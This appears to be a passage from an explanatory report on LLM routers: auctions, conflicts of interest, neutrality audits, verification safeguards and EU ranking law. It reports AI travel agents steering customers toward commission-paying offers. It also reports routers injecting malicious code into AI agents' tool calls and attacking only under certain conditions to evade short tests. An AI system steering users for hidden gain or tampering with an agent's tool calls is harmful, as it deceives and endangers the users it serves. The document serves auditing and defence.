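Newcomers also pose a risk to users, because the router doesn't yet know how good they are. In tests of Llama 3.3 70B by He and colleagues, one provider got only 56% of school maths answers right. When they replayed the answers, a learning rule that weighed cost and accuracy approached the best fixed choice of provider within hundreds of requests. It avoided the bad provider partly by luck, because that provider was also expensive. If it had been cheap, a rule that favours promising but untested providers would have sent it users' requests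 before discovering the fault.

He and colleagues therefore recommend sending a new provider only test prompts until it passes. Users pay for these tests in the auction by Rontogiannis and colleagues, who suggest that providers could share the cost because the eventual winner benefits. A fee that the router refunds after a successful trial would make providers contribute without charging honest newcomers in the long run.

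### What live markets pay for

No live router appears to combine second-price payments with fines for failed answers. Rontogiannis and colleagues note that providers on existing platforms usually charge a fixed price per token. OpenRouter doesn't bill for failed runs, but it also doesn't fine providers for wrong answers.

The closest thing to a live auction is The Grid, which was serving production traffic as of February 2026, according to its documentation. Customers buy a standard grade of service rather than a particular model, in units of a million tokens that expire after four hours. Suppliers post prices in an order book, as on a stock exchange, and the cheapest offer fills first. Each grade has minimum requirements for a general intelligence score, speed, reliability and the length of inputs and answers. Customers don't pay for responses that miss these requirements, according to The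 Grid's *FAQs*, and a supplier that falls below them stops receiving traffic for that grade.

These rules reward reliable delivery, but the specification doesn't cover whether each answer is correct. Even if it did, withholding payment for failures wouldn't be enough to select the best provider. In the earlier example, a provider paid only for accepted answers breaks even by charging its cost divided by its success rate, which is $0.033 for A, $0.0125 for B and $0.0083 for C. C can undercut B, although it fails twice as often. A grade with a minimum success rate of 75% would exclude C, but providers would have no reason to exceed 75% unless doing so lowered their cost per accepted answer.

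Such a market could correct the ranking by making the provider compensate the user for each failure. If the compensation is $0.10 minus the provider's price, the user is equally well off whether the answer passes or fails. The break-even prices are then $0.04 for A, $0.03 for B and $0.045 for C, so B can offer the lowest price. If B charges just under $0.04 to beat A, it earns about $0.04 for each accepted answer and pays about $0.06 for each rejected one. These are the same amounts as in the outcome-based auction.

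## Hold the router itself to account

Auctions, audits and fines keep providers honest only if the router applies them fairly. A router that earns more from some choices than from others has a reason to apply them unfairly, and its customers usually see only the answer. If a router sends a medical question to a cheap general model while claiming to use a specialist one, a bad answer looks like the specialist's mistake. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriRouter* that reputation is a weaker deterrent when customers can't tell whether the router or the model is at fault.

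### How the router makes its money

Suppose two models could answer a request equally well, one for 1 cent and the other for 4 cents. An aggregator that charges 5% of spending earns 0.05 cents if it picks the cheaper model and 0.2 cents if it picks the more expensive one. The fee therefore rewards the aggregator for picking the expensive model, but only weakly. The customer pays 3 cents more for the model so that the aggregator can earn 0.15 cents more, and may leave if they notice. Large customers can leave quite easily. According to Sacra's *Routing Commoditized by Cloud and Open Source*, a company with its own engineers can do much of the basic routing itself, and Microsoft includes a model router in its AI platform.

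Ownership creates a stronger conflict of interest. If the aggregator's owner also trains the 4-cent model and can run it for 2 cents, choosing that model earns the owner 2 cents, ten times the larger fee. Meta would have this conflict if it launched its planned router, Switchboard.

A router inside one developer's product can be biased the other way. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model answers, so OpenAI saves money each time the router picks the cheaper one.

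### A provider with two models

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this kind of product as a game between a provider and a subscriber. The provider commits to a routing policy. The user, who knows the policy, decides whether to try again after a failed answer or give up. Each attempt uses the provider's computing power and the user's time. If the user gives up, the provider incurs a penalty P, which is the revenue it expects to lose because the user might cancel.

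Suppose a finished task is worth $1 to the user, and the two models compare as follows.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Cost of the user's wait per attempt | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| Chance of success | 40% | 80% |
| Provider's average cost per success | 2.5 cents | 6.25 cents |
| Cost of the user's wait per success | 12.5 cents | 10 cents |

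Both models are worth the wait, so the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. The provider prefers the standard model because it costs less per success, but the user would be 2.5 cents better off with the reasoning model. Mahmood calls this difference the misalignment gap.

The gap can be much larger when only the reasoning model is worth waiting for. Suppose a task is worth 20 cents to the user and the standard model succeeds 20% of the time. An attempt with the standard model brings the user 4 cents on average but costs 5 cents in waiting, so the user will keep trying only if the chance of getting the reasoning model after a failure is high enough. If losing the user would cost the provider more than about 5.4 cents, it does best to offer the smallest chance that keeps the user trying, which is 1 in 11 after each failure. Compared with using the reasoning model from the start, this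 saves the provider 0.9 cents per task and leaves the user 11 cents worse off.

A provider may even gain by slowing its models down. If competition fixes the subscription price, the provider can't charge more for heavy use, but it can discourage heavy use. In the first example, the provider spends an average of 2.5 cents per task because the user keeps trying. If it makes the standard model so slow that another attempt isn't worth the wait, the user gives up after the first failure. The provider then spends 1 cent on the attempt and has a 60% chance of incurring the penalty, P, so if P is 1 cent, its expected cost falls to 1.6 cents.

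Slowing down is profitable whenever P is lower than the cheapest model's cost per success, which is 2.5 cents here. If a subscriber is worth $100 in future revenue, P is that low only when fewer than one in 4,000 abandoned tasks leads to a cancellation. But if a long programming task costs $2 per success, slowing down is profitable as long as fewer than one in 50 abandoned tasks leads to a cancellation. The incentive is therefore strongest for expensive tasks and for users who are unlikely to leave.

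This is a theoretical result, not evidence that any provider slows its models for this reason. The game also assumes that users know the routing policy and that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Mahmood suggests that providers guarantee a level of service or let users choose the model. Billing by the token would change the incentive, because the provider would also earn money from failed attempts and might want users to keep trying.

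### What an outsider can check at OpenRouter

When OpenRouter announced its sale to Stripe in August, it promised to give users every model "on equal footing". It said this commitment "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company", and that routing would depend only on what was best for the user. Stripe is a payments company, so it has less reason to favour one model than a model developer would. However, it may sell payment services to companies whose models OpenRouter ranks.

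An outsider can test part of the promise by sending requests in separate conversations and recording which provider answers. If two providers look equal on all six published inputs, about 800 requests give an 80% chance of detecting a 55–45 split. But the split could reflect a small difference in measured reliability, and an outsider can't calculate the correct shares without the unpublished weights. A sudden shift in the shares after a new commercial agreement, with no change in the inputs, would be stronger evidence of favouritism, but outsiders may not know about such agreements.

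An auditor with access to the router can run a cleaner test by replaying the same requests, changing only who owns each model or what fee it brings in, and counting how many of the router's choices change. *TourMart* (2026) uses a similar method to measure whether AI travel agents steer customers towards offers that pay a higher commission. It keeps the offer and the traveller the same and compares how often the traveller accepts with and without the influence of commission. In one setup with a Qwen model, commission raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, more than chance would plausibly explain, though that figure doesn't apply to model routers.

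### Routers that tamper with answers

A router can also do harm even when it chooses the right model, because it normally handles both the request and the answer in readable form. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) studied 28 paid routers bought through online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls, which an AI agent may run on its user's computer. Seventeen routers used login credentials that the researchers had planted as a trap, and one stole cryptocurrency.

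That is about 4% of the paid routers and 2% of the free ones. The routers came from informal markets and aren't a random sample, so the percentages are weak evidence about established aggregators. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could miss them. This is an observed case of cloaking, which is still only a forecast for providers.

Choosing a reputable router reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that in March 2026 attackers got malicious code into the routing software LiteLLM. A request may also pass through several routers, and the customer usually knows only the first.

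### Safeguards and what each one proves

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that detecting bad routers isn't enough, because any router can still read and rewrite what passes through it. The paper therefore combines existing safeguards into layers that users, routers and providers can adopt in phases. Each phase is meant to bring an immediate benefit, even before the whole industry joins. A prototype that works with LiteLLM improved users' privacy, with a loss of performance that the paper described as acceptable.

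Other papers from 2026 show what individual safeguards of this kind can prove.

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the customer's software | A tool call breaks none of the customer's rules | Whether the model wrote that call |
| Provider's signature | The provider returned this answer to this request | Whether it ran the advertised model, and why the router chose it |
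| Attested router | Approved software stayed within the customer's limits | Whether it chose the best permitted seller |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The router followed a rule it had committed to | Whether that rule is fair |

The customer can add the first safeguard without the provider's help. Liu and colleagues tested software that blocks any tool call not covered by the customer's policy. They also tested screening for unusual responses and a log that nobody can alter undetected. A signature requires the provider's help but takes only about 4 milliseconds in the system Yao and colleagues built.

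*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes an attested router, which runs inside secure hardware so that even its operator can't read or alter the traffic. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, address the problem that the company choosing the route also writes the records used to explain and bill for it.

In this design, the customer sends a contract with each request. It might tell the router to start with provider A and use B only if A times out. A router that went straight to B would break the contract, even though B is on the list. After the answer, the software signs a record of every attempt, the token count the provider reported and the price, so the customer can recalculate the bill. The prototype completed 30 live requests, and in separate tests the added delay was typically under half a millisecond. But the token count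 still comes from the provider, and if the contract lets the router start with any of ten providers, the customer can't tell from the record whether it picked the best one.

Yao and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Their router keeps a private index of example prompts, each linked to a model. It finds the examples most like a new request, and the models linked to those examples become eligible to answer it. An independent auditor inspects the index beforehand, and the router publishes a commitment that ties the router to that version. For each request, the router can then prove that the chosen model was eligible. A second proof shows that the customer's messages reached the model intact and that any added instructions came from an approved set.

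The selection proof takes about 22 seconds to generate, compared with roughly 4 to 12 hours for a general-purpose tool. The system adds only about 4 seconds to each conversation turn, presumably because it generates much of the proof while the model is answering. If the router chooses a model once and keeps it for the whole conversation, the delay averages 0.11 seconds per turn.

The proof doesn't cover how the router chooses among several eligible models. It also relies on providers to be honest and not collude with the router, so it can't replace tests for model substitution. If the index linked every medical prompt to a model from the router's owner, the router could still prove that it had followed the index, so the auditor also has to judge whether the rule is acceptable.

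### How much of the rule to publish

Search engines keep many details of their ranking rules secret to slow manipulation, but sellers can still copy the winners, as in Raifer and colleagues' contest. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a fair rule from one that favours the router's owner.

How much harm publication does depends on what is published. If providers learn that speed counts, many will become faster, which is the intended result. If they learn the test questions, they can prepare for them without improving anything else. Publishing exact weights falls in between, because it helps honest providers decide what to fix but also shows dishonest ones the easiest way to gain traffic.

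OpenRouter publishes its routing inputs and plans to give providers private feedback, which is a reasonable starting point. A router could go further by publishing all its fees and ownership ties, showing an independent auditor the weights it gives each input, and keeping only the test prompts and their timing secret. It could also try delayed disclosure, an untested idea in which it would publish a digital fingerprint of the current weights and release the weights themselves six months later. Outsiders with the old measurements could then check past decisions, and providers could not exploit the released weights if the router had changed them in the meantime.

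### Laws on ranking and paid placement

The closest existing law is the EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation. It requires online marketplaces to explain the main factors in their rankings and why those factors matter more than others. They must also disclose whether sellers can pay for a better position and whether they treat their own products differently. They don't have to publish their algorithms, or details that would be reasonably certain to help someone deceive consumers by manipulating the results.

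The regulation is still in force in early December 2026, but it may soon be repealed. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament. Göhsl's *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that repeal would also create a legal problem, because the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, borrows definitions from the regulation.

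Regulators have used the law. According to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*, Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed in November 2025 to change its terms, and Booking changed its terms in January 2026 to meet a French deadline.

The regulation probably doesn't apply to most model routing. It covers services through which businesses based in the EU offer goods or services to consumers there, and it defines consumers as people acting outside their trade or profession. A company that routes its software's requests through OpenRouter isn't a consumer, and many providers are based outside the EU. When a router chooses only among one developer's own models, there are no outside sellers for the regulation to protect. The regulation might apply to an assistant that helps private individuals buy from competing European sellers.

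Other laws cover parts of the problem. EU consumer law bans undisclosed paid placement in search results shown to consumers, and US law against deceptive practices could apply to a router operator that promised neutrality while secretly selling traffic. Business customers can protect themselves with more certainty by writing the regulation's disclosure duties into their contracts with the operator.

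### A checklist for auditing a router

1. **Follow the money.** Ask for every fee, rebate and ownership tie that makes one choice more profitable for the router than another.
2. **Get the rule in writing.** It should list the inputs, their relative importance and the date of each change. An independent auditor should see the exact weights.
3. **Swap the labels.** Replay the same requests with the models' owners and fees exchanged. The choices shouldn't change.
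4. **Try the options the router rejected.** Send a random sample of requests to other models and providers too, and compare the cost per acceptable answer. Consistently expensive choices suggest a bias towards fees, and consistently weak ones a bias towards saving the router's own costs.
5. **Recalculate the bills.** Check the route, failed attempts, token counts and prices against the customer's instructions and, where possible, the provider's records.
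6. **Look for tampering.** Compare what the provider sent with what the customer received, in long sessions as well as short tests.
7. **Check the way out.** Customers should be able to choose a model and provider themselves without extra delays or charges.
8. **Hear from the sellers.** Find out whether providers that lose traffic receive the evidence and get a prompt retest.
9. **Repeat the audit** whenever the router's owner, fees or selection rule changes.
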